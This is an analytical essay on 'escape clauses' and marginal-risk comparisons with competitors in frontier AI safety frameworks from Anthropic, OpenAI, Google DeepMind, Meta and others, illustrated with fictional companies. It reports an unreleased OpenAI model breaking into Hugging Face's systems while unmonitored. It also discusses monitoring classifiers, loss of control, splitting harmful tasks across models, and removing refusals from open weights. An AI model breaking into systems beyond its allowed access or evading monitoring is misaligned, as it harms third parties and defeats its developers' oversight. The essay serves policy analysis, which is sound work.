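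The footnote's placement offers one protection, because Anthropic attached it to the rule on policy changes. Under that rule, the board approves each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also receives the company's safety reports, and Anthropic promised to update the public text before any change takes effect. Lowering the safeguards would therefore presumably require board approval and a new published version, although this isn't explicit in the footnote.

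| | The 2023 proposal | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the clause | Others' scaling is unacceptably dangerous, and other remedies have failed | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Another developer has passed or will soon pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk |
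| Who decides | The developer | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust and governmental authorities | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust |
| What the developer must admit | Its own scaling is no longer safe | Nothing specific, but it must make a compelling case | The overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems |
| Whom it must tell | Employees, the board and state authorities | Governmental authorities beforehand, and the public where possible | The US government, when it argues for regulation; the footnote names no audience for the admission |

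Version 1.0 lacked METR's admission, but this probably mattered little because the exception was so narrow that Anthropic could almost never have used it. Version 1.0 also involved governments before the decision, whereas METR required only that the developer inform them and work with them on wider limits.

The 2024 footnote restored part of the admission and added the duty to lobby. It applied to a competitor with weaker security, a much more likely situation than a rogue state about to destroy the world. But Anthropic dropped the requirement to consult governments and the promise to put its case to the public. This made the clause easier to use, and invoking it still required less of the developer than invoking METR's.

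Anthropic changed how it treated competitors' models less in the thresholds than in the consequences of crossing them. For biological and chemical weapons, it still measured a model's help against the online resources of 2023, so a rival's newer model couldn't keep Claude below the threshold. Competitors' models became relevant again once Claude had crossed it. They may also have affected the tests of the safeguards. In version 2.1, Anthropic asks testers to show that attackers can't consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm "relative to other available tools", which could include other companies' models. The matching test in version 1.0 didn't include this comparison.

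In version 2.1, Anthropic also no longer promised that it could afford a pause, though it did promise to rehearse one and to prepare "internal stakeholders" for it. A company with money set aside for a pause loses less by waiting, so it has less reason to invoke an exception.

### Early criticism

*Responsible Scaling*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), called Anthropic's policy a commendable first step but found that it needed improvement on several practices the British government recommended. Other early readers worried about the incentives the policy would create.

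One of them objected to the rule that a model could move down a safety level when dangerous information became more widely available. Suppose Larkspur's model is safe except that it explains one step in making a weapon. If those instructions appeared on a public website, the model would no longer add anything to the baseline, and Larkspur could relax its safeguards. Larkspur would therefore have an incentive to see the instructions published.

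The incentive could have subtle effects, such as leading Larkspur to stop objecting when others published risky research. It's hard to imagine a company posting weapon instructions to save money on filters, and the critic didn't claim that any had. The critic accepted the other half of the rule, that better defences could justify weaker safeguards, since laboratories may handle a pathogen less strictly once a treatment exists.

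The same reader pointed out that public information isn't always an equal substitute for a chatbot's answer. A search engine may record who looks up bomb-making instructions and pass the record to the police. If a chatbot gives the same instructions and nobody is monitoring it, an attacker is less likely to be caught, even though the instructions aren't new. The objection also applies to comparisons with a competitor's model, because the competitor may monitor its users more closely.

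In the comments on *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a forum copy of METR's proposal, one reader made the broader criticism that it was inadequate to base commitments on the risks developers notice rather than the risks that exist. Another argued that the plan needed a clear threshold for stopping that nobody could game. A third was optimistic about finding thresholds, set below the dangerous level, that would be hard to game too much. According to a later comment, nobody knew how to write a policy that would predictably avoid being either far too aggressive or very weak. This difficulty helps explain why a company would want an exception and why outsiders would distrust one.

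### How binding the commitment appeared

When Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced these clauses, people argued over what the company had originally promised. One critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, and that outsiders should hold it to this. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the commitment. The critics argued that if the commitment had always depended on what competitors did, Anthropic could have said so plainly.

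Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, replied that the company had always been able to revise its policy, which had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He wanted these policies to push companies into building safeguards and to test rules that governments could later adopt. A voluntary pause by careful companies alone was never one of his main goals. He said he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and he held the company responsible for that.

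His "always" is hard to reconcile with version 1.0. The emergency it describes involves a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, which is very different from a competitor that hasn't made similar commitments. Under the footnote on the baseline, a competitor's dangerous model also couldn't excuse Anthropic's. For nearly thirteen months, readers were right to interpret the policy as committing Anthropic to pause regardless of what its ordinary competitors did, though Anthropic could still rewrite the policy.

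From October 2024, the text supports Karnofsky better, but readers had to look for the exception. In the opening lines of version 2.1, Anthropic calls its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The exception for competitors is in footnote 17, on page 13. Anthropic's list of the notable changes made in October 2024 omits the footnote and describes the update as "maintaining our commitment" not to proceed without adequate safeguards.

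Other writing about these policies also encouraged the stronger reading. *RSPs are pauses done right* said the policies let laboratories scale only as evaluations permit. Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment states near the start that developers will delay their models if necessary, and mentions escape clauses only in its discussion of limitations. METR was more careful about a related misunderstanding. It edited its proposal in October 2023 after readers worried that the proposal seemed to offer voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. The proposal now states that voluntary commitments won't be enough.

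*On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* had already criticized people for conflating Anthropic's policy with the ideal one that ARC Evals (now METR) had in mind. The escape clause is a good example. Someone who knew only METR's proposal would have expected Anthropic to tell its staff and the authorities that its scaling was unsafe before going ahead, but no version of Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2025 required that.

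## OpenAI's clause and the difficulty of meeting its conditions

OpenAI adopted its escape clause in April 2025, six months after Anthropic added its footnote, and attached more conditions than Anthropic did. The clause is also easier to find because it has its own section, headed "Marginal risk", in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and appears in the change log. According to the log, the new version will "clarify" the company's focus on marginal risk, but that word understates the change because the 2023 framework contained no comparison with competitors.

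### The conditions

Suppose Larkspur copies OpenAI's clause word for word and wants to release Larkspur 3 without the missing security. It first has to "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer, say Marlow, has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability, and that Marlow lacks safeguards comparable to the ones Larkspur has committed to. Larkspur then has to judge that lowering its requirement would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If it goes ahead, it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than Marlow's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

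This closes several gaps in Anthropic's wording. Marlow must already have the system, so a forecast isn't enough. Larkspur can lower its safeguards only in the same area of capability, so Marlow's carelessness about cyberattacks wouldn't justify weaker protection against biological weapons. If the two companies have identical filters and are both four months late with their security, neither can cite the other, because neither is more protective. Larkspur must also remain more protective than Marlow for as long as the adjustment lasts, so if Marlow improves its safeguards, Larkspur has to improve too.

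OpenAI doesn't define rigorous confirmation or require anyone outside the company to agree that it has been achieved. It also doesn't specify who will receive the supporting information, or whether the public acknowledgement will come before the weaker safeguards take effect. It does define severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

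*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes these documents for often leaving unclear who makes the final decision. OpenAI's framework does make this clear. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's commercial success, or someone the chief executive designates, would rule on the exception. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without consulting it. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

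### Competitors' models outside the clause

The framework mentions competitors' models in one other place, where none of these conditions apply. Before a release, the Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, including any public evidence of their safeguards.

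Suppose Larkspur's filters stop 85% of attackers. Its advisers would normally want 95%, but Marlow's filters stop only 50%, so the advisers decide that 85% is sufficient. Larkspur has concluded that it met a requirement rather than lowering one, so it has no adjustment to announce and no duty to prove that it is stricter than Marlow.

OpenAI may not have intended this. The group could use the same information to ask for stronger safeguards, for instance if attackers might combine a rival's model with OpenAI's. OpenAI also promised stronger requirements for sufficiently minimizing risk when it released the framework (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). But a developer that found the escape clause's conditions too demanding could get much the same result through this judgement, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

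### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI had no models with Critical capability, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI's rule was to halt further development until it had. But the exception clause also covers Critical systems, so OpenAI had reserved the right to lower safeguard requirements it hadn't yet written.

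OpenAI did not update its Preparedness Framework before concluding that a model had reached a Critical threshold. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. That post still linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to the announcement of April 2025.

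OpenAI was still using the framework's levels in November, when it rated another model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. No new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the April 2025 clause is probably still in force. The rewrite could tighten the clause, delete it or leave it unchanged. In August, OpenAI promised to strengthen its safeguards for monitoring, alignment and containment, which have little to do with competitors.

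OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has its own procedure for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. When OpenAI published it, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's 2023 framework gave the "on-the-ground work" to a specialised Preparedness team, which might have investigated a rival's model. OpenAI disbanded the team in late July 2026 and divided its biological and cyber work among other groups, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian technology site iXBT. Those groups may do the work just as well, but OpenAI no longer has a separate team whose main job is to assess the most extreme risks.

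### Has the rival crossed the threshold?

Six months after OpenAI adopted the clause, Williams and colleagues set out three questions that a developer must answer before it cites a competitor's weaker safeguards as grounds for an exception. A biased developer can skew each answer, but even a scrupulous one would struggle with the questions.

To find out whether Marlow's model has crossed a threshold, Larkspur needs to know the full extent of the model's capabilities. When OpenAI assesses its own models, it tests a version that almost never refuses, on the highest settings and with the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later get more out of the model.

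Larkspur can't do this with Marlow's model if Marlow sells access but keeps the weights private, because Larkspur can then test only the product on sale. If the model declines to explain how to grow a virus, Larkspur's testers can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or safeguards are blocking the answer. An honest team that relies on its own tests will therefore tend to underrate the rival model. If it relies on Marlow's published results instead, it may overrate the model, since Marlow may have used easier tests or exaggerated.

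If Larkspur underrates Marlow's model, it keeps its stronger safeguards and loses some money, but if it overrates the model, it lowers its safeguards for no good reason.

Larkspur needs only one qualifying competitor, so the chance of wrongly finding one also grows with the number it assesses. Suppose it assesses five rivals, none of which has crossed the threshold, and each assessment has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the rival has. If the errors are independent, even an honest team with a fairly accurate test has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of wrongly finding at least one that qualifies.

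OpenAI has had trouble judging even its own models. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Constantin quotes, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had built that model and could test it freely, but it would know much less about a competitor's unreleased system, which the clause also covers.

The first question is easier to answer if the rival cooperates. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and Williams and colleagues think such exchanges could support these assessments. But the kind of careless company the clause addresses is probably the least willing to take part. The question is also easier to answer if the rival's model is open-weight, because Larkspur can download it, train away its refusals and test it as thoroughly as its own models.

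### Are the rival's safeguards weaker?

OpenAI describes three main ways to protect a model against malicious users. The developer can make the model refuse harmful requests even when users try to trick it, monitor usage and stop people who misuse the model, or restrict access to trustworthy customers. Larkspur can test Marlow's refusals by trying to get around them, and it can learn something about the access restrictions by opening an account. But it can see very little of the monitoring, and almost nothing of the security that protects Marlow's weights from theft.

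According to Constantin, OpenAI's newest protection is to run classifiers on the internal activity of its most capable models, sampling every token (a word or piece of a word) that they process. The classifiers are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and they add about 20% to the computing required. A competitor that examined only the models' answers could not know about this monitoring, and could honestly conclude that OpenAI's safeguards were much weaker than they are.

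The extra computing also helps explain why a developer might want to use the clause. Using a fifth more is a heavy burden if rivals don't do the same.

Honest assessors will tend to make the same mistake about other companies. They may also mistake a different method for a weaker one. Training a model on a written set of principles, for example, could stop the same share of attacks as filtering its answers. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous methods for measuring how well their own safeguards work. The UK's AI Security Institute has proposed some, but it isn't clear how many companies use them. Without a common measure, whether two companies' safeguards are comparable is largely a matter of opinion.

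According to InfoCom, OpenAI didn't know during one of its 2026 pauses whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It would need to know this to use its escape clause, so if it took the word "rigorously" seriously, it couldn't have invoked the clause at that point.

### Would total risk stay the same?

Even if Larkspur knows for certain that Marlow's model is just as capable and less well protected, it still has to work out what would happen if it weakened its own safeguards, which depends on the kind of harm.

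For deliberate misuse, the argument behind the clause is that an attacker whom Larkspur turns away will use Marlow's model instead. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this to be true: attackers must know that Marlow's model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold.

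Suppose 200 people a year try to use AI to plan a serious attack. Marlow's safeguards stop 50% of those who try its model. Larkspur's stop 95%, and Larkspur is considering lowering this to 55%, which would still be stricter than Marlow's.

| What the 200 attackers do | Attackers who get help now | Attackers who get help after Larkspur's change |
|---|---|---|
| All of them use only Marlow's model | 100 | 100 |
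| Half use only Marlow's model and half use only Larkspur's | 55 | 95 |
| All of them try both models | 105 | 145 |

In the first row, the clause works as intended, and Larkspur's stricter safeguards protect nobody. In the second, half the attackers use Larkspur's product, which they already know, because they haven't heard that Marlow's model is dangerous or can't get it to work. Weakening Larkspur's safeguards then raises the number of successful attackers by almost three quarters. The third row assumes that the two companies' safeguards fail independently, but a trick that defeats one set will often defeat the other, so the real increase would be smaller.

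The second row is probably closer to reality than the first when Larkspur has the more popular product. Williams and colleagues give the example of bad actors who choose a well-known model over a riskier one because they don't know which is riskier. Switching from a commercial chatbot to an open-weight model can also be hard, since the user may need expensive hardware and the skill to set it up. A state intelligence service would manage this easily, but a lone attacker with little training might not. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons is about help for such novices.

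OpenAI's duty to announce the adjustment could help attackers. To justify weaker safeguards, Larkspur would want to publish evidence that Marlow's model is dangerous and easy to misuse. Attackers who hadn't known this would learn it, and they would also learn that Larkspur was relaxing its own protections. Larkspur could instead share the evidence privately with a government, which the clause seems to allow, but then the public couldn't check it.

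On the third condition, Williams and colleagues cite *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, in which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) divided harmful tasks between two models of that period. A capable model with good safeguards got the difficult but innocent-looking parts, and a weaker model with poor safeguards got the easy but malicious parts. In some experiments a person decided how to split the task. In others the weak model wrote harmless questions for the strong one and used the answers to finish the task. The pairs succeeded much more often than either model alone at producing code with security holes, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets.

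These results suggest that a second model can do more than substitute for the first, but they don't directly show that lowering safeguards adds risk. The capable model helped while its safeguards were working, because it received only harmless questions. Weaker safeguards would matter for steps that are both difficult and obviously malicious, which neither model would otherwise complete. The experiments also paired a strong model with a weak one, whereas the clause applies to a rival whose model is dangerous on its own. Combining two strong models would add less, though one might still be better at chemistry and the other at writing software.

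Theft works a little differently, because a thief needs only one copy of a dangerous model. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance each year of stealing Marlow's model and a 2% chance of stealing Larkspur's. If the two chances are independent, thieves have an 11.8% chance of getting at least one. If Larkspur relaxes its security until the chance of stealing its model is 9%, the combined chance rises to 18.1%, even though Larkspur is still the safer of the two. The clause makes much more sense if Marlow has published its weights, because anyone can then download a dangerous model without stealing it.

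Accidents depend mainly on how many people use a model. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice, help with suicide attempts, and the delusions some users develop in long conversations with chatbots. Suppose one user in ten million comes to serious harm each year under strong safeguards, and one in a million under weak ones. If Larkspur has 300 million users, weakening its safeguards would raise the number of people seriously harmed from 30 a year to 300. Marlow's model, whose safeguards are equally weak, doesn't reduce that number unless Larkspur's new users would otherwise have used it.

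This objection is weaker against OpenAI's clause than against the general practice. OpenAI counts only severe harms, and it lets itself adjust safeguards only for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Other policies cover protections for users in a mental health crisis. OpenAI doesn't explain whether many separate injuries could together count as a severe harm.

The argument for the clause is weakest for loss of control. An attacker who already has one dangerous model may not need another, but each model that could act against its developer's wishes adds to the risk from the others. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. With ten such models it is about 9.6%. The total would stay at 1% only if the models always failed together, and then the world would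 face all of them at once. Williams and colleagues also worry that escaped models could make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code and strategies.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows on a small scale why the comparison with rivals fails here. OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI wasn't monitoring it. If a competitor had been just as careless, OpenAI's model would have done the same damage, and there might have been a second incident.

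Staying slightly stricter than a rival gives little protection in such a case. Suppose Marlow's model carries a 1% chance of a loss of control, and Larkspur's carries a 0.1% chance with full safeguards. The total risk is about 1.1%. If Larkspur weakens its safeguards until its model's chance is 0.9%, the total rises to about 1.9%. Larkspur is still more protective than Marlow, but the total risk has grown by more than two thirds. An honest assessor would have to call that a meaningful increase, so OpenAI should hardly ever be able to use the clause for this kind of risk.

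### What staying more protective achieves

The rule does stop developers from citing each other to lower their standards indefinitely. Suppose Larkspur blocks 95% of dangerous requests and Marlow blocks 90%. Without the rule, Larkspur could cite Marlow and drop to 85%, Marlow could then cite Larkspur and drop to 80%, and so on. With the rule, Larkspur can drop only to just above 90%, and Marlow can't drop at all because it has no weaker developer to cite.

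The same reasoning applies to any number of developers. If they all follow the rule, the least protective one can never use the exception, so exceptions can't lower the industry's lowest standard. The others may still lower their standards towards it, which is a loss, but they can't go below a level that at least one developer had already reached without citing another.

This protection disappears if a third developer has no such rule. If a company called Quill cuts the share of dangerous requests it blocks from 50% to 20%, Larkspur and Marlow may lower theirs to just above 20%. The rule preserves the order of the three companies but doesn't hold any of them to a particular standard. If Quill releases an open-weight model and users train away its refusals, almost any safeguard would be more protective than Quill's.

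An open-weight model is the easiest rival to investigate, and Larkspur can confirm nearly everything about it, so Larkspur can meet the first condition. It also has to do very little to stay stricter than a model with no working safeguards. The only real limit left is Larkspur's judgement that total risk wouldn't meaningfully rise, which outsiders would find hardest to check.

The rule also assumes that everyone can rank two sets of safeguards. Suppose Larkspur has better filters than Marlow but weaker security. Larkspur can argue that it is stricter overall because most attackers use the product on sale, so filters matter more. Marlow can argue that it is stricter because a single theft would make every filter useless. Each could then cite the other to justify slightly relaxing its own stronger safeguard. OpenAI could prevent this by promising to be at least as strict as the rival on each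 safeguard, but its clause refers only to "a level more protective than the other AI developer".

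## Thresholds defined by comparison at Google DeepMind and Meta

A developer that invokes OpenAI's clause has to announce it, but if the comparison is part of the threshold itself, the developer invokes no exception and has nothing to announce. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, has the clearest example of this problem, although Meta has since rewritten the framework and Google DeepMind now makes its comparison at a later stage.

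### Meta's uniqueness test

Meta defined its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, a sequence of events that could end in catastrophe. A model reached the highest level, Critical, only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model", as quoted by Williams and colleagues.

Suppose Larkspur adopts this test. Larkspur 3 and Marlow's model can each guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The yearly chance of an attack is 1% if neither model is on the market and 2% if one or both are. With Marlow's model on sale, Larkspur correctly concludes that the attack could happen without Larkspur 3. Marlow concludes the same about its own model. So neither model is Critical, although together they have doubled the chance of an attack.

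Lawyers call this a "but-for" test, and Williams and colleagues note that some legal systems abandon it in cases like the asbestos mines.

The test works better before anyone has released a dangerous model. If Larkspur and Marlow are both holding theirs back, each model would be the only one of its kind on the market, so each is Critical and both companies keep waiting. Once Marlow releases its model, Larkspur 3 stops being Critical even though it hasn't changed. Larkspur may not even need to wait for that release, because the test depends on a prediction about whether an attack would occur without its model. If Larkspur expects Marlow to release next month, it could already predict that the attack would occur anyway.

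The problem can also arise when developers' models differ. In the online discussion *marginal risk is bs*, one participant argued that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another disagreed, giving the example of three developers with independent 80% chances. If those are chances of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it to 96%, so that developer's marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points, or about a thirtieth of the total. If each developer's chance were 1%, its marginal risk would be about a third of the total. A developer's marginal risk is therefore the smallest share of the total when its competitors are most dangerous, which is when an outsider would most want everyone to stop.

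Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model that fell short of the Critical level could still be barred from release, because the prescribed response for the High level was "Do not release". But the framework's scope was also comparative. It covered models that would match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a dangerous model slightly behind the leader could fall outside it.

### What Meta changed in 2026

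In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. Under the earlier version, a model had to be an essential controlling factor to "uniquely enable" the scenario. Two models can both be material factors in the same attack, so Larkspur 3 and Marlow's model would now both cross the threshold.

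Meta also changed what it compares a model with. It considers only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that AI makes possible for the first time. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) described Meta as asking whether people could already achieve an outcome with existing tools, including other frontier models. Meta now asks whether they could achieve it without general-purpose AI, so a rival's chatbot no longer stops an outcome from counting as net new. The scope is also wider and now includes any model that Meta trains with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, even if a competitor has a better one.

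Some of the new tests don't depend on what competitors release. In cybersecurity, for instance, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model succeeds less than 75% of the time in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and doesn't require specific safeguards against cyberattacks.

Meta's uplift studies could still bring other AI models into the baseline, because its definition of such a study gives the control group textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". Suppose novices complete 20% of a dangerous procedure with textbooks and a search engine, 60% with Marlow's model and 62% with Larkspur 3. Larkspur 3 triples what novices can do with textbooks and a search engine, but adds only two percentage points to what they can do with Marlow's model, so Larkspur could use the second comparison to conclude that its model isn't a material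 factor. The definition allows this, although it would be hard to reconcile with the rest of Meta's framework, which leaves AI out of the baseline. Uplift studies are only one kind of evidence, and Meta compares some results with the performance of human experts instead.

Under what remains of the old test, a model is also Critical if its release could uniquely enable a scenario and no safeguard could reduce the risk. The test matters less than it did, because a dangerous model that isn't unique still counts as High, and Meta won't release it until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. But the Critical level also restricts further development, so two companies with equally dangerous models that they couldn't make safe might both keep developing them, unless development itself could contribute to a catastrophe, which is a separate ground for the Critical rating.

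Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". That seems fair for the thresholds, which more models should now cross, but it's less clear for what Meta commits to do once a model crosses them. Meta changed the response to a Critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The main text still bars further development until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, while the summary table requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels". Meta also promises to secure a Critical model's weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", and a company could claim that almost any expensive measure is not commercially practicable.

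Outsiders can at least see more of the reasoning, because Meta now promises a report with each major release that gives the risk level, the evidence for it and test results from comparable models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that the company's safeguards reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in its own products. Two Meta employees, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the risk level.

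### Google DeepMind's comparison after the threshold

In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a sentence about its adoption of the protocols depending on others. This was potentially a very large exception, because the company could have cited it to set aside any part of the framework without showing that a particular rival had a dangerous model. Google DeepMind deleted the sentence that September but kept the reasoning behind it. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still states that its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

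In this version, the thresholds for misuse don't depend on competitors. Google DeepMind measures the harm a model could add against a baseline without generative AI, so Larkspur 3 would cross the threshold no matter how many similar models were on sale. When the company later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, one factor it may consider is whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. If so, releasing its own model probably adds little risk.

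This resembles the judgement that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes outside the escape clause. Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk don't require the company to announce that a rival's model affected the decision, or to stay more protective than the rival. Most of its examples involve rivals with weaker safeguards, but the examples don't limit what the company may decide.

The wording on security is looser. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each threshold, based on a scale by the research organisation RAND. For biological weapons it is "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's second level. But the company may accept lower security if it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. Suppose Larkspur and Marlow have both reached only level 2. Their security matches, so under this wording each could call its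 own adequate. OpenAI's requirement to be more protective than the rival would rule this out.

The condition for adjusting the recommended levels has also changed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the February 2025 version allowed an adjustment if a model was much like other widely available models that had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since September 2025, the example has been similarity to public models with weaker security. The earlier condition offered some evidence of safety, because many people had used a similar model without a known disaster. The later one offers no such evidence, because its reason for allowing weaker security is that stronger security would achieve little, which holds even if the other model has already caused harm.

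Google DeepMind is more careful about models that could automate AI research or escape human control. The factors it considers when deciding whether to release or use such a model do not include what other companies' models can do. This fits the argument that each uncontrollable model adds to the danger from the others. But the comparison with other companies' models still applies to the security of such models. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall, but one that still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

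Microsoft and Amazon also built the comparison into their thresholds in their first frameworks, from February 2025. Microsoft's baseline includes the open-weight models available at the time, so every new open release raises it. In the wording that Williams and colleagues quote, Amazon's only example of an existing tool is internet search. Amazon's baseline rises in the same way if its existing tools include chatbots, but much more slowly if they don't.

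### When the alternative is free to download

The reasoning behind these tests is strongest when the other model is open-weight. If Quill publishes the weights of a model as capable as Larkspur 3, four more months of security work at Larkspur would protect almost nothing. The European Code of Practice also appears to permit the comparison for security in this case.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, bases the scrutiny an open release needs on how it compares with the best closed models. A release more capable than those models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified checks. Z.AI publishes open-weight models itself and so has an interest in light rules for most of them, but concentrating effort on the releases that could make the most difference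 seems sensible.

The comparison has to be between the models as attackers could use them. Users can train the safeguards out of an open model, and the gap between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger. Suppose Quill's old and new models each complete 10% of a dangerous procedure on release day, because both refuse most of the questions. With the refusals removed, the old model completes 40% and the new one 70%. If Quill tested only the released versions, it would find no marginal risk, although the new model is much more dangerous. The framework therefore recommends testing what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights. According to the framework, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives, so many claims of low marginal risk probably rest on little evidence.

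Larkspur's filters would still protect against a lone novice who lacks the hardware and skill to run Quill's model. This protection may not last, because a skilled team can remove its safeguards and republish a version of the model that ordinary users can run.

An open release also raises a moving baseline permanently, because Quill can't withdraw its model the way Marlow can. Every developer that compares itself with public models can keep citing Quill's mistake. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends lower capability thresholds for open models, partly for this reason and partly because their developers can't monitor who uses them.

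A developer also has options between publishing a model and withholding it, such as releasing it in stages. With GLM-5.3, vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access, and the weights became public only after the safety evaluations were complete. A staged release doesn't prevent the baseline from rising, but it gives the developer time to find out by how much it will rise and gives defenders some time to prepare.

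### How small increases accumulate

The table follows the earlier example in which each release adds a tenth of the existing risk, starting from 1% a year.

| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 1.33% | 10% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |

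Every release would pass a rule that allows increases of up to 10% over the existing risk. If the limit were instead 25% above the starting level of risk, the first two releases would pass and the third would not.

These increases can add up even if models are substitutes and an attacker needs only one. If attackers always use the most dangerous model available, and each new model is 10% more dangerous than the best one before it, the total still follows the table. This assumes that every release adds the full allowance, which is pessimistic. Many releases add no dangerous ability, and better defences could lower the total between releases.

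A limit on each release also rewards developers for releasing more often. If a Larkspur upgrade would raise risk by 30%, the upgrade fails the 10% test. If Larkspur splits it into three releases that each raise risk by about 9.1%, all three pass, and the public faces the same risk a few months later.

### Fixed baselines and limits on total risk

The simplest remedy is to state the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline with roughly the technology of 2023 from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. A developer could report its model's risk against both. In the opening example, Larkspur 3 adds 0.1 percentage points of risk compared with a competitor's current model and 1.0 point compared with a world without AI. A reader who saw both figures would know that most of the risk comes from models already released,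 including Larkspur's own.

A stricter remedy is what the Frontier Model Forum describes as a static historical standard, which a developer would set at a date such as 2023 and never adjust. The standard is clear and consistent, and it prevents what the Forum calls "risk creep", the accumulation shown in the table above. But the Forum also argues that a fixed standard could hold back developers whose rivals use weaker safeguards, that it may be impossible to sustain without industry-wide or international rules, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Forum left the choice of standard open. Its members at the time were the six companies that Williams and colleagues later found making or hinting at comparisons with competitors.

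The Forum suggested one compromise. Developers would promise safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough information for others to compare them. If everyone kept that promise, safeguards would stop getting weaker. Risk could still rise as models become more dangerous, because a filter that stops 95% of attackers would still let 5% through to a model that is twice as dangerous.

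Only a limit on total risk deals with that directly, but it leaves open who gets to use the allowance. Suppose the limit is 25% above the starting point and Larkspur and Marlow have each made one release from the table. Quill can now raise the existing risk by only about 3.3%, even if its model is no worse than theirs. Unless somebody divided the allowance among them, developers would have a reason to release before others used it up. Somebody would also have to estimate the total risk, which no company can do from its own tests. Perhaps the closest existing proposal is in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which asks developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities should change the threshold for release. It also ties the acceptable level of risk to how much harm society can absorb. Regular reviews would be useful, but the framework sets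 no numerical limit that would stop the third release.

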